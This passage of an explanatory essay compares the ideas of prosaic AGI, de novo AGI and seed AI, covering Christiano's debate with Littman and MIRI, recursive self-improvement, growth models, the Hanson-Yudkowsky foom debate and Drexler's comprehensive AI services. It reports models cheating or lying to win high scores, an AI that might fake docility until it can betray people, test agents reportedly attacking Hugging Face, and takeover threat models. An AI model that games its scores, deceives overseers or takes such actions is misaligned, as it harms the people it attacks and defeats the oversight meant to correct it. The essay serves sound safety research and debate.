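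Littman concluded that AGI was many breakthroughs away and that nobody could yet do productive work on its risks. He thought that getting better at specifying what people care about was a great research problem, and he worked on it himself, but he valued it for today's systems. He saw no long-term safety benefit because nobody knew what AGI would look like. He added in an email that it was a mistake to treat intelligence like a physical quantity. Physicists can predict what happens when more energy is concentrated in one place, but Littman saw no basis for assuming that more raw computation would produce more of whatever makes intelligence powerful.

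Littman's worry about brittleness has not held up well, since the same broad family of methods now produces systems that work for hours on hard software and mathematics. His conclusion also wouldn't follow even if AGI did need several breakthroughs. Christiano had argued that such an AGI would probably still use many existing techniques, and that researchers would still need to solve whatever makes those techniques hard to align. For instance, attaching a new planning algorithm to a network trained for profit would leave the shareholders in Christiano's example no better off.

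Some safety researchers do expect new ideas. In *AI Genius Returns To Warn Of "Ruthless Sociopathic AI"*, Shapira interviews Steven Byrnes of the Astera Institute, who still expects a shift from language models to more brain-like AI. Byrnes thinks it will be less friendly than today's models, so he is already working on making it safe.

Kaufman wondered whether the possibility of prosaic AGI was the main disagreement between Littman and people like Christiano, though it may not have been. When Kaufman asked him to suppose that AGI needed only a lot more engineering, Littman found this hard to imagine but guessed that even then he wouldn't count loss of control among the most urgent problems.

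### Can anyone align a system that nobody understands?

Researchers at MIRI agreed with Christiano that prosaic AGI would be dangerous, but doubted that anyone could align it. Like Soares, they thought that people need a theory of how a powerful system thinks before they can trust it, and that training doesn't supply one. For example, a network might learn to make good guesses about unproved mathematical statements without anyone finding out what makes such a guess reasonable.

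Christiano replied that a claim of impossibility has to cover every method anyone could ever devise, and that no argument for this claim was nearly rigorous enough. He also thought that the research would be worthwhile even if MIRI turned out to be right. People would then know that they couldn't catch up on alignment after building prosaic AGI and would have to rely on coordination to prevent a catastrophe. Strong evidence that the problem was insoluble might also persuade AI researchers to take another approach.

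He explained his optimism in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an August 2019 interview. In his experience, algorithmic problems that people can state cleanly usually turn out to be either impossible or fairly easy. He put the chance of solving AI safety on paper in advance at one in three or better, and gave odds of about two to one that there was a non-trivial alignment problem. He warned that he had made up all his numbers and would give different ones if asked again.

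Soares and others cite evolution as a case where selecting for one thing produced minds that want another. In the interview, Christiano found this less worrying because no one was trying to make humans friendly as they evolved. He thought that people who did try could probably breed animals that were somewhat smarter than humans and also friendly and docile. Breeding resembles AI development more than evolution does in one respect, because developers also choose what to reward. But breeders need to be able to tell which animals are docile, and an animal smarter than its breeder might learn to fake docility. Christiano said he would change his mind if an AI were nice only so that people would trust it until it could betray them.

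Christiano and MIRI also disagreed about what it meant that many AI researchers remained unconvinced. MIRI's researchers thought the problem was already known to be hard, so failing to convince others was a bad sign. Christiano wasn't yet convinced himself, so he wasn't surprised that others weren't. He expected clearer evidence to appear if prosaic AGI did prove impossible to align, and he thought people who saw it might decide not to build the system.

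### From prosaic AGI to prosaic alignment

"Prosaic alignment" originally meant work on aligning AGI that people build without new ideas about intelligence. AISafety.info still defines it by that assumption, and adds that the research is often concrete and empirical because researchers can test their proposals on existing AI systems. One of its examples is debate, in which two AIs argue for different answers and a person judges between them. Another is iterated distillation and amplification. A person works with several copies of an AI to do better than either could alone, developers train a new AI to imitate the team, and the process repeats with the new AI.

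If AGI will resemble current models, then researchers can learn something about it from experiments on those models. Over time, people have also come to use the term "prosaic alignment" for the experiments themselves. Someone who trains a chatbot to flatter its users less may be doing prosaic alignment in this later sense without having any opinion on how people will build AGI. *Real AGI*, an online post about how to define the term AGI, even contrasts prosaic alignment work with most writing on aligning superintelligence.

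Christiano would not have drawn that contrast. He used "prosaic" to describe the ideas behind a system, without implying that the system was weak. His main concern in 2016 was superhuman AI, and the organisation in his example ends up stronger than the police. He wanted people to prepare because he thought ordinary methods might eventually reach very high levels of ability.

Confusing the two senses also confuses two criticisms. Littman's criticism was that AGI would need new ideas, in which case experiments on current models might study the wrong kind of system. The other criticism applies even if AGI is certain to be prosaic. It is that a fix that works on today's models may fail on stronger models of the same kind. For example, developers can rely on people to spot bad answers while those people know more than the model, but not once the model knows more than they do, even if no new ideas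 went into improving it.

### Christiano's warning in November 2026

In the first of three Hinton Lectures, in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano said that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He sees some risk even in the next six to twelve months, according to the transcript in 80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking only for himself.

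He put the chance of a takeover at something like a coin flip if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can. He hopes they won't do that and that the real chance is therefore much lower, but he considers it exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses. He stressed that any such number is subjective. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) notes that in September he had estimated the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. The coin-flip estimate doesn't necessarily revise those figures, because it assumes the fastest possible development. The 10% figure in the 2019 interview was instead a rough guess at how much of the future's expected value people would lose by failing to align AI.

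Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), observes that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016. Christiano was already worried then about a system that pursued profit because profit was the score. He now argues that training produces models that seek high scores and increasingly cheat or lie to get them, and that punishing them for cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. His main example is an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to 80,000 Hours' summary of the lectures, the attack developed much as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and did not aim to take over completely.

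Christiano thinks AI companies should probably slow down now. His own research has moved away from what most people now call prosaic alignment. He leads the Alignment Research Center, which is developing a theoretical backup plan in case today's alignment methods fail completely. He told BetaKit that the plan's chance of success is closer to 10% than to 50%.

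## What makes a system a seed AI?

A seed AI is a program that is supposed to become much more capable by improving itself. Some definitions require only that people designed it to do this, others that it succeeds, and others that it is the first in a line of such systems.

### Turing's child and Good's machine

In 1950, Alan Turing estimated that sixty people, each writing about a thousand digits of program a day as he did, might finish programming an adult mind in fifty years. He suggested programming a child's mind instead, which he hoped would need little mechanism, and then educating it. In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) calculates that the teaching would take less than 1% of the effort, because raising a child takes part of one adult's time for twenty years.

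Turing's child machine starts small, as a seed AI does, but it grows by being taught and never redesigns itself. The idea of self-redesign came from the statistician I. J. Good in 1965. He imagined a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion."

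Good starts with a machine that already outperforms everyone and leaves open how people would build it. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) also quotes John von Neumann, who thought that growth could begin at a much lower level. He argued that machines below a critical level of complexity can only build simpler machines, while those above it can build more complex ones. Anyone who wants to build a seed AI is betting that people can write a program above such a threshold but far below human intelligence.

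### Yudkowsky's version

Yudkowsky used the term "seed AI" before his 2001 text *General Intelligence and Seed AI*. In *Re: AI*, a 1999 mailing-list post, he said he had invented it, and in a follow-up he said he had published it more than eight months earlier. He used it to mean an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its overall architecture. It would redesign itself to be more intelligent, use the added intelligence to redesign itself again, and continue until it reached the limits of its hardware or became clever enough to build new infrastructure with nanotechnology.

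In May 2000, Yudkowsky announced a guide to building a seed AI in *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* and declared that the theory of general intelligence had arrived. The early milestones in *Milestones for GISAI* (2001) were more modest. The program's parts first had to work separately, then produce a single thought together, with the programmers planning every step of that thought in advance.

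*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) explains why a mind that helps to build itself might differ from a human one. Evolution can't easily rework old parts of a design when newer parts depend on them. For example, DNA has 64 three-letter "words" but uses them to specify only 20 amino acids and a stop signal. Reassigning a spare word would wreck almost everything in a complex organism unless millions of other changes happened at once. Programmers routinely make coordinated changes, and a program with some intelligence could start to make them too. Yudkowsky compares human programmers, who have no sense for code, to blind painters who place one pixel at a time. The program might have such a sense, as people have a sense of sight.

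He also warns that a seed AI is not a way around the problem of building intelligence. A weak AI can understand only small parts of itself, so at first it would tune minor components using measures of success that its programmers supply. Yudkowsky describes how the division of labour might then change:

- The AI is about as useful as an optimising compiler, a tool that makes programs run faster without changing what they do.
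- It improves a handful of its own components, but this hardly speeds up the project.
- It does a significant share of the work, while people provide nearly all the creativity.
- It makes the same kinds of improvements as people, but people are better at it or have more time.

Only after these stages would the AI match its programmers and then overtake them.

### Designed to improve, improving or first in line

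*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* lists three definitions of a seed AI: an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement; a "strongly self-improving process"; and "the first AI in a series of recursively self-improving systems." The first two come from Yudkowsky's 2002 paper, so they do not represent rival schools of thought.

Yudkowsky uses "strongly" to mean that the improvements make the improver itself more intelligent. Human culture is only weakly self-improving. Knowledge makes it easier to acquire more knowledge, but the brains acquiring it stay roughly the same. Evolution is his other example of weak self-improvement, since it produced more intelligent animals without becoming a more intelligent process.

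The three definitions can give different answers about the same system.

| System | Designed to improve itself? | Strongly self-improving? | First in the series? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program built to rewrite itself that never gets any better | Yes | No | No |
| An ordinary coding assistant that unexpectedly starts to improve itself, and gets better at doing so | No | Yes | Yes |
| The tenth version in that assistant's line, still improving | No | Yes | No |

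The criteria also differ in when someone could apply them. An inspector could learn from a project's plans whether its designers intend the program to improve itself. To find out whether the program improves itself strongly, the inspector would have to measure it over several rounds of improvement. Nobody can be sure that a system is the first in a series until later systems in the series exist.

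The LessWrong wiki entry on seed AI also requires the AI to rewrite its code without human intervention. This would exclude the system in Yudkowsky's early stages, when people do most of the work. It seems better to use "seed AI" for the design and "recursive self-improvement" for what happens if the design works. Otherwise "failed seed AI" would be a contradiction in terms, and every attempt so far would be hard to describe.

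### When does a change count as recursive?

Yampolskiy separates three things a program might do to itself. Self-modification changes the code without making it better. Some computer viruses rewrite themselves this way so that security software won't recognise them. Self-improvement makes a program better at its job, as when a genetic algorithm tries many versions of a solution and combines the best ones, but the method of improvement stays the same. Recursive self-improvement also makes the program better at improving. Such a program could replace its original algorithm with a completely different one, more than once.

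A seed AI must do more than run on its own code. Yampolskiy gives the example of an optimising compiler that processes its own source code. The first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second another 3%, and after a few more passes there would be nothing left to gain. The first two passes together give a gain of about 24%, which is useful but not an intelligence explosion. The compiler runs faster but still applies the same optimisations.

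Yampolskiy also excludes improvements that come from buying more of the same hardware. Adding memory makes a system faster, but a system that invents a faster kind of memory may have become better at improving itself. Yudkowsky, however, counts extra hardware among a seed AI's advantages. He cites an estimate that human ancestors took five million years to increase their prefrontal brain capacity sixfold relative to other primates. Computing power that doubles every 18 months grows sixfold in 3.9 years, and a project with an impressive result could raise money to expand its hardware faster than that.

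Judging improvement is harder for a general system than for a compiler. A new version might be better at proofs and worse at conversation, and it isn't obvious whether this counts as progress. It is also unclear what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to if successive versions replace nearly all of the code. Yampolskiy suggests thinking of the process as a system trying to create a different system that is better at achieving the same goals.

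People can take part in recursive improvement. Yampolskiy calls the improvement direct if the system makes all the changes itself, and indirect if it has outside help. When scientists use better software to build better AI, he doesn't quite count this as self-improvement, because the scientists themselves stay the same. In 2015, he knew of no working software that improved itself recursively.

### Eurisko and the Gödel machine

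Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s, came closer than most programs to being a seed AI. It used heuristics, which are rules of thumb such as "look at extreme cases," and could also revise them. Some of these were rules for finding good rules, so changing one could affect everything the program found later.

Both programs made promising starts and then stalled. Hall attributes this to a limit on search. Each discovery gives a program more pieces to combine, so the number of possible next steps grows, but most of those steps lead nowhere. With 10 pieces there are 45 possible pairs, and with 1,000 there are almost 500,000. Unless the program gets better at choosing which steps to try at least as fast as their number grows, new discoveries take longer and longer to find.

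Yudkowsky thought Eurisko's results were significant, though controversial and perhaps a little exaggerated. He was surprised that later AI projects made almost no use of self-modifying heuristics. He guessed this was because the source code wasn't open and the design was too complicated to rebuild in an afternoon.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical design that replaces trial and error with proof. It may rewrite any part of its own software, including the part that looks for improvements. But it makes a change only when it can prove, from formal assumptions about its hardware, its surroundings and its goal, that making the change now is better than continuing to search. The LessWrong entry calls it a rigorous specification of a seed AI.

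This makes the Gödel machine much more cautious than Eurisko. If a new rule has worked on every problem tried so far, but nobody can prove that it will keep working, Eurisko could keep it, while the Gödel machine would have to reject it. Some real improvements can't be proved from a given set of assumptions, and proofs of the others may take far too long to find. Yampolskiy describes the approach as considering every possible program up to some length, which guarantees finding a better one if it exists but isn't feasible in practice. As with the computable version of AIXI, each extra bit of length doubles the number of programs to consider.

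A system could instead design a replacement and test it, as a scientist would. According to Yampolskiy, the field's fundamental open problem is whether any system can deliberately invent one more capable than itself.

### Hall and the bootstrap fallacy

Failures like Eurisko's led many AI researchers to dismiss the idea of a machine that improves itself without limit as the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall presents their case at length but rejects it.

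Part of the case is that every self-improving program had stalled. Another argument is that chimpanzees learn a great deal but will never build even a chimp-level AI, and individual humans don't become endlessly more intelligent either. The theoretical argument is that a system needs strong assumptions about what it is likely to encounter in order to learn quickly, but these assumptions limit what it can learn. For example, a program that assumes every pattern is a straight line needs only two points to learn one, but it can never learn a circle.

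Hall's main answer is that science as a whole doesn't seem to have a ceiling. A single scientist forgets, ages and becomes set in their ways, but others try different assumptions, and eventually someone tries a good one. If people can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a community of such machines that works as science does. Evolution is also evidence against a ceiling. It faced the same growing search as AM, and would have stalled at single-celled life if there were no way to keep the search manageable.

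The scientific community has greatly improved human knowledge but has barely changed the human brain, so it is a case of what Yudkowsky defines as weak self-improvement. Its progress shows that learning can continue for a very long time, but not that a mind can keep redesigning itself.

Hall expected any takeoff to be slower than the alarmed predictions of the time. Average human intelligence wouldn't be enough, since most people can't do AI research, and unlimited feedback would need a community of machines at the level of research scientists. Hall predicted that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers." That prediction now looks wrong, since programming turned out to be one of the things language models do best.

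### A simple model of growth

Yudkowsky compares self-improvement to a row of dominoes. An improvement matters both for its own effect and for the further improvements it makes possible. If each one leads to *k* others on average, a single improvement leads to a total of

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

improvements, counting itself, as long as *k* is below 1. The total is 2 if *k* is 0.5, 10 if it is 0.9 and 100 if it is 0.99. At 1 or above, the sum has no limit. A system slightly below the threshold and one slightly above it may look almost the same at first.

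This says nothing about speed. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, also by Yudkowsky, quotes a 2010 review by Anders Sandberg that found a notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur. One of the simplest possible models is

dC/dt = aC^r.

Here *C* is the AI's capability, dC/dt is how fast it is improving, and *a* sets the overall pace. The exponent *r* is the returns to capability, or how much a more capable AI speeds up its own improvement. When capability doubles, improvement becomes about 1.4 times as fast if *r* is 0.5, twice as fast if it is 1, and 2.8 times as fast if it is 1.5.

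If C starts at 1, the solution is C = (1 + (1 − r)at)^(1/(1 − r)), or C = e^(at) when *r* is 1. The following values use *a* = 0.1 per year.

| Year | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.4 | No finite value |

The last column follows from the doubling times. If *r* is 1, capability doubles every 6.9 years. If *r* is 0.5, the first doubling takes 8.3 years and the second 11.7. If *r* is 1.5, the first takes 5.9 years, the second 4.1 and the third 2.9, and infinitely many doublings fit into 20 years.

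Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* makes the same point about separate rounds of improvement. If each round takes a year, capability is finite on any date, even if every round multiplies it by a thousand. But if the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into two years. Capability would then grow without limit even if each round added only the same small amount. No real machine could do this, so a result like the one at year 20 only shows that the model no longer applies by then.

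David Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion corresponds roughly to *r* = 1, because it assumes that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next AI. Yampolskiy's description of recursive self-improvement combines two conditions that the model separates, getting better at getting better and avoiding diminishing returns. An AI with *r* = 0.5 meets only the first, since it improves faster every year but still has diminishing returns.

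The value of *r* may also change as a seed AI develops. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody could infer from the history of human culture that a seed AI would grow at least exponentially in its early stages or at most exponentially later on. He expected people to do most of the early work, in which case the AI's own capability would hardly affect the pace.

### What the model leaves out

The equation has no separate term for computing power. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes two ways the feedback loop might stall. New algorithms might become harder to find, or software improvements might depend on computing power that nobody can increase as easily. Experiments also take time. If training and testing a new system takes three months, even a brilliant designer has to wait that long for the result or find a way to learn the same thing from a smaller test.

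Sceptics often ask whether AI could design and build better chips fast enough. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that it might not have to, because better network designs, training methods and data could make AI much more capable on existing hardware. Whether these gains could continue for long is an empirical question, and the article calling for experiments attributes experts' disagreement to a lack of strong evidence.

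A seed AI also improves itself without human labour. Suppose AI does 90% of the work of AI research instantly and people do the remaining 10% at their usual speed. If the tasks have to happen one after another, research becomes at most ten times faster, however capable the AI gets. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, similarly argues that a general-purpose AI that could do every household job but couldn't work in an AGI laboratory would produce only ordinary growth, because the speed of human thought would still limit research.

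*C* is hard to measure, and its apparent growth depends on the scale used. Growth that is exponential on one scale is linear on another that is the logarithm of the first. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, list measuring intelligence and testing new versions among the difficulties of recursive self-improvement. They expect diminishing returns at every level of improvement, including an AI's hardware, learning and code. But they argue that the combined gains could still produce a mild form of superintelligence, even without recursion.

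### Could one small project pull ahead?

In 2008, Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson debated whether a single AI project could improve so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their exchange. "Foom" is slang for such a sudden improvement.

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that claims its tools improve one another. It stops selling them, keeps every gain to itself and plans to take over one industry after another. Hanson thought investors should be very sceptical, because companies normally do better by trading with specialists than by making everything themselves, and good ideas leak to competitors. Farming and industry each made the world economy grow much faster, but no small group kept most of the benefit.

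Robin Hanson compared UberTool to the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, whose team built tools to make itself better at building tools. The team's inventions included the computer mouse, but it did not get far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop wasn't recursive enough. A mouse helps someone edit a document but doesn't change the brain that comes up with the ideas, whereas a seed AI would improve the part of itself that comes up with them.

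They also disagreed about what makes a mind powerful. Hanson thought it was mostly a large stock of knowledge and skills, which many people must build up and rivals can buy or copy. Yudkowsky thought a few insights into design could matter far more, and pointed to humans and chimpanzees, which have similar brains but very different achievements. He also doubted that AIs with different designs could easily exchange what they had learned.

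In the growth model, a lot could depend on *r*. Suppose two projects follow the equation and one starts 10% ahead. After 19 years, its lead is about 5% if *r* is 0.5 and still 10% if *r* is 1. If *r* is 1.5, the leader is about 200 times as capable as its rival. However, the calculation assumes that neither project learns from the other, which Hanson thought was unrealistic. A high *r* helps Yudkowsky's case only if the leader can keep its discoveries to itself.

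Hall's community of research-level machines falls between the two positions, since a single owner might run the whole community. The leading AI developers in 2026 are large companies with enormous computing budgets, which is closer to what Hanson expected than to a small team with a clever design. But none of them began with a seed AI in Yudkowsky's sense, so the case the two men argued about hasn't occurred.

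### Why neural networks looked like poor seeds

An earlier version of the LessWrong entry says that neural networks and evolutionary algorithms might be much less able to improve themselves than a program built to do so. This made sense if self-improvement meant reading and editing one's own code, because a neural network has little code and billions of unlabelled parameters.

Yudkowsky had a low opinion of neural networks as a route to general intelligence. In 2002, he called them generically intelligent but not generally intelligent, because people could train them on many kinds of problem without getting a complete mind. He wrote that early enthusiasts, who claimed that neural networks had the same parallel architecture as the human brain, should at most have compared the networks to an earthworm's brain.

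But an AI doesn't have to understand its parameters to build a better AI. People improved neural networks for decades without understanding them, by changing the design, the data or the training method and then training a new network. An AI that was good enough at research could do the same. This would be less like a program editing itself and more like Yampolskiy's picture of a system that creates a different, better system. Eric Drexler's report for the Future of Humanity Institute is even further from the idea of a self-editing program, because it describes improvement spread across many separate AI services.

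The difficulty of reading a network's parameters still matters for safety. According to another early version of the LessWrong entry, a seed AI with a friendly goal would stay safe indefinitely, because it would reject any change that it predicted would alter the goal. This is true only if the AI can predict the effect of a change. A network that trains a successor may be no better able to check the successor's goals than its developers were to check the network's.

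People who expected neural networks to make poor seeds were therefore mostly thinking about self-editing, and they overlooked the possibility that the networks would help to train their successors. Neural networks were already doing this in a small way by 2016, when Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues used AI to find better optimisation algorithms for training them.

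## Can one system fit all three terms?

One system can fit all three terms if "de novo" means only that nobody copied the design from a brain. Suppose a company trains a language model with existing methods and then puts it in charge of developing its successors. If this line of models reaches AGI, it will be de novo in Eth's broad sense. It will also be prosaic, because nobody needed new ideas about how intelligence works, and a seed AI, because it took over its own improvement.

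The three terms can overlap because each answers a different question:

- Did people engineer the design or copy it from a brain? They engineer de novo AGI.
- Does building it take new ideas about how intelligence works? Prosaic AGI takes none.
- After some point, who does the improving, people or the system? A seed AI improves itself.

An answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. Knowing that a car is electric doesn't tell anyone who is driving it.

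### Seven cases

The table below assumes that each system works well enough to reach AGI, which is generous to most of them. It uses "de novo" in the broad sense.

| System | Engineered or copied? | New ideas about intelligence? | Who improves it? | Terms that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI-like agent | Engineered from a mathematical theory | Yes, to run on a realistic computer | People, since the agent's formula never changes | De novo |
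| Gödel machine | Engineered from a mathematical theory | Yes, to find useful proofs fast enough | The system | De novo, seed |
| Language model improved by human staff | Engineered, though training sets the parameters | No | People | De novo, prosaic |
| Language model that does AI research | Engineered, though training sets the parameters | Not at first | Increasingly the system | De novo, prosaic, seed |
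| Whole brain emulation | Copied | Probably not | People | Prosaic, but only by the letter |
| Emulation that edits itself | Copied, then altered | Not at first | The system | Prosaic by the letter, seed by some definitions |
| Simulated evolution | Neither, since people write the rules of selection but not the design | No, given enough computing power | An automatic process outside the evolving programs | De novo, arguably prosaic |

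The first six rows cover six of the eight possible combinations of answers. The other two are emulations that require a new idea about intelligence, where either people or the emulation itself makes the later improvements. These are also possible. For example, a team might scan a brain perfectly but get only noise from the simulation until someone worked out how brains store memories.

Some designs are partly engineered and partly copied from the brain. Neuromorphic AGI is one example. Eth mentions another, a simulation of a generic human brain, which falls between neuromorphic AGI and the emulation of a particular person.

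Whether a system needs new ideas can depend on the hardware. With a computer vastly faster than any that exists, someone could build Hutter's computable version of AIXI without learning anything new about intelligence, so it would be prosaic AGI. On a real computer, it would need a shortcut that nobody has found. A forecast of prosaic AGI should therefore state how much computing power it assumes, as well as a date.

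Simulated evolution depends on hardware in the same way. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* quotes a definition in which genetic algorithms run on computers fast enough to repeat the work of natural selection within a human timescale. Nobody would have to understand the resulting minds. But the process wouldn't be a seed AI, because the rules of selection stay the same while the programs get better. According to Yampolskiy, Yudkowsky calls cases like this, where one component improves another, "non-recursive optimization". An evolved program that later began to redesign itself might be a seed AI.

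An emulation that edits itself is closer to Yudkowsky's idea. In a 2006 mailing-list reply to the researcher Eric Baum, who saw no real distinction between weak and strong self-improvement, Yudkowsky suggested that Baum try thinking his neurons into running at 200 MHz instead of 200 Hz. People can learn better ways to think, but they can't make their neurons a million times faster. Yudkowsky argued that a mind gains more power the more deeply it can change its own workings. An emulation could change itself much more deeply than a biological person can, since its neurons would be software.

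An emulation whose edits made it better at editing would count as a strongly self-improving process, which is one definition of seed AI. It wouldn't meet the definition that requires an AI designed for self-modification, because most of its design came from evolution, which wasn't aimed at self-modification. It might also choose to improve slowly. Eth points out that any edit could change an emulation's values, and expects emulations to avoid becoming agents they don't want to be.

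### Is an emulation prosaic?

An emulation fits the wording of Christiano's definition. It would replicate human behaviour more literally than a language model does, and its builders could copy a brain without a theory of how it produces intelligence.

Even so, Christiano was clearly thinking of machine learning, which alignment researchers could already experiment on in 2016, and not of emulations. He had in mind systems trained on a score such as profit, whereas an emulation's motives would come from the scanned person.

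An emulation might also fail Christiano's other condition, that the builders run into no unknown unknowns. Even a team that needs no theory of intelligence could discover halfway through that some unstudied process inside neurons affects how people think.

The scaling heading in *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* excludes emulation, but it is narrower than what Christiano meant by prosaic AGI. A definition closer to his meaning would be AGI that people could build from existing machine learning methods without new ideas about how intelligence works.

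### When the label changes along the way

Suppose the company's language model discovers a new principle of learning in 2030 and builds its successor on it. If the old model was already AGI, the company's first AGI was prosaic. If the successor is the first AGI, it isn't prosaic, even though a prosaic system invented it.

In this second case, the people at the company may have no new ideas and may not even understand the model's discovery. Christiano's definition doesn't specify who must have the ideas, because in 2016 it was natural to assume that people would. For alignment, it shouldn't matter who had the new ideas. If the new principle makes existing safety methods useless, researchers have to start again, and they may have less time than they would after a human discovery.

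A seed AI that achieves recursive self-improvement in Yampolskiy's sense is likely to replace its basic algorithm repeatedly. If it started out prosaic, it would probably stop being prosaic at some point. "Prosaic" and "de novo" therefore describe a single version of a system better than the whole series of versions.

Emulation can also lead to a system that needs a different label. Eth expected emulated people to build de novo AGI eventually. An emulation that kept rewriting itself might also replace so much of the original brain that "copied" no longer described it, though there would be no obvious point at which this happened.

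### Comprehensive AI services

So far, "the system" that does the improving has meant a single program or a line of successors. Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that AI could improve recursively without any such system, and called this model comprehensive AI services. A service is a task, such as translating a document, that an AI performs for a person or another program.

The argument assumes that advances in AI will gradually automate human tasks. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks, so AI will gradually automate those too. As it does, research speeds up and produces better AI, which automates more of the research. These research tasks include designing chips, developing training algorithms, searching for better network designs and writing tests. They are only loosely connected, and none requires an AI that can do everything.

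In a simplified example, one service designs chips and another designs neural networks. Better chips let the network service test more designs, and better networks make the chip service more capable. If each makes the other 10% better every round, both are about 2.6 times as good after ten rounds, even though neither has edited itself.

Drexler also separates developing a product from using it. A translation program doesn't need to be able to design translation programs. Self-driving cars don't each have to learn alone, because a central service can combine data from millions of miles of driving a day, train an improved version and test it before sending it to the cars. In this model, general intelligence is the ability to develop new services on demand, and many systems provide it together.

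Drexler thought this was a more direct path to an intelligence explosion than a self-improving agent, because any technology capable of producing such an agent could first speed up ordinary research. He saw little reason for developers to seal the whole process inside one opaque program, since that wouldn't make it simpler. He also thought the services would be safer, since a component heavily optimised for a narrow task would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination." But he warned that combinations of components might behave in unexpected ways, and that the services would make it easier for someone to build a dangerous agent.

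### Does "seed" still apply?

Whether comprehensive AI services count as seed AI depends on the definition. They would be a strongly self-improving process, because better AI would do better research. However, nobody would have designed the services as a whole to understand and modify themselves, and it would be hard to identify the first AI in the series.

In the 2006 exchange, Baum proposed that the top level of an intelligent system could be very simple, like an auctioneer who only picks the highest bid, while the parts below it improve. Yudkowsky replied that this had little to do with recursive self-improvement, because an AI could turn its entire intelligence to improving itself whichever parts did the work. A loose collection of modules with no central intelligence could therefore still be a seed AI. The main difficulty is that Drexler's services might belong to hundreds of companies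 that buy from one another, whereas Baum's modules belong to one AI.

What counts as one system is partly a matter of convenience. Drexler accepts that "self modification" can be a natural name when new code automatically replaces the old and it is convenient to treat the process as internal. A company whose model trains its own replacement comes close to this. It might look like a seed AI to someone who considers all its models and software together, and like a set of services to someone who considers them separately. Yampolskiy takes a middle position, counting several AIs that improve AI together as a case of indirect recursive improvement.

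Language models have made the single-system view more plausible than it was in 2019. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* criticises the original report for neglecting foundation models and giving the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task. One foundation model can now handle many tasks. If the same model writes the code, runs the experiments and judges the results, the separate research services start to look like one system doing several jobs. However, Drexler's picture doesn't depend on training every model from scratch. The later update *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years* still describes systems made of many parts, with services that can include AI research.

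It seems best to call Drexler's process recursive improvement and to keep "seed AI" for cases where one identifiable system, or one line of successors, does most of the improving. The difference would matter to anyone trying to stop the process. Yampolskiy would like a seed AI to improve until it reaches a chosen level of intelligence, then pause and wait for instructions. A developer might build such a pause into one program, but a market of services would stop only if many separate organisations stopped.

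### The case for treating the terms as rivals

The argument for overlap depends on the broad reading of "de novo". Under the narrow reading, de novo AGI requires new fundamental insights and prosaic AGI requires no new ideas about intelligence, so no AGI can be both, and a system can fit at most two of the three terms. The Gödel machine is de novo and a seed AI, while the language model that does AI research is prosaic and a seed AI.

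An AGI built from existing networks might count as both de novo and prosaic if a mathematical discovery had made those networks a thousand times cheaper to train. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* includes insights in mathematics, algorithms or software under de novo AGI, but Christiano's definition of prosaic AGI rules out only new ideas about how intelligence works. The overlap looks like an accident of wording. People who expect AGI to need a breakthrough usually mean one about intelligence, so they do disagree with people who expect prosaic AGI.

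People who use the three terms as forecasts also disagree about what is holding AGI back. Those who expect narrow de novo AGI think the bottleneck is a missing insight. Those who expect prosaic AGI think it is computing power, data and engineering, and those who expect a seed AI think it is building the first system good enough at AI research to take over that research. These forecasts suggest spending money on theorists, chips and automating research, respectively.

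A hypothetical forecaster might give a 95% chance that people will engineer AGI rather than copy it, a 70% chance that it will need no new ideas, and a 40% chance that AI will do most of the improving. These chances can total 205% because one AGI can have all three properties. But if the forecaster estimates the chance that each bottleneck is the main one, the total can't exceed 100%. The chances might then be 25% for insight, 45% for scale and 30% for automating research.

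Drexler's argument is partly a forecast of this kind. Drexler expected a self-improving agent to need conceptual breakthroughs, while comprehensive services could grow out of the ordinary automation of research. On that view, betting on the classic seed AI means betting against the prosaic route, even though the definitions allow a seed AI to be prosaic.

Bottlenecks can change, so the rival view is right only about forecasts of a single bottleneck. Computing power might be the main limit until a model becomes good at AI research. That model might then run into a problem that no existing method can solve, and find the missing insight itself. All three bottlenecks matter in turn in this forecast, so no single term fully describes it.

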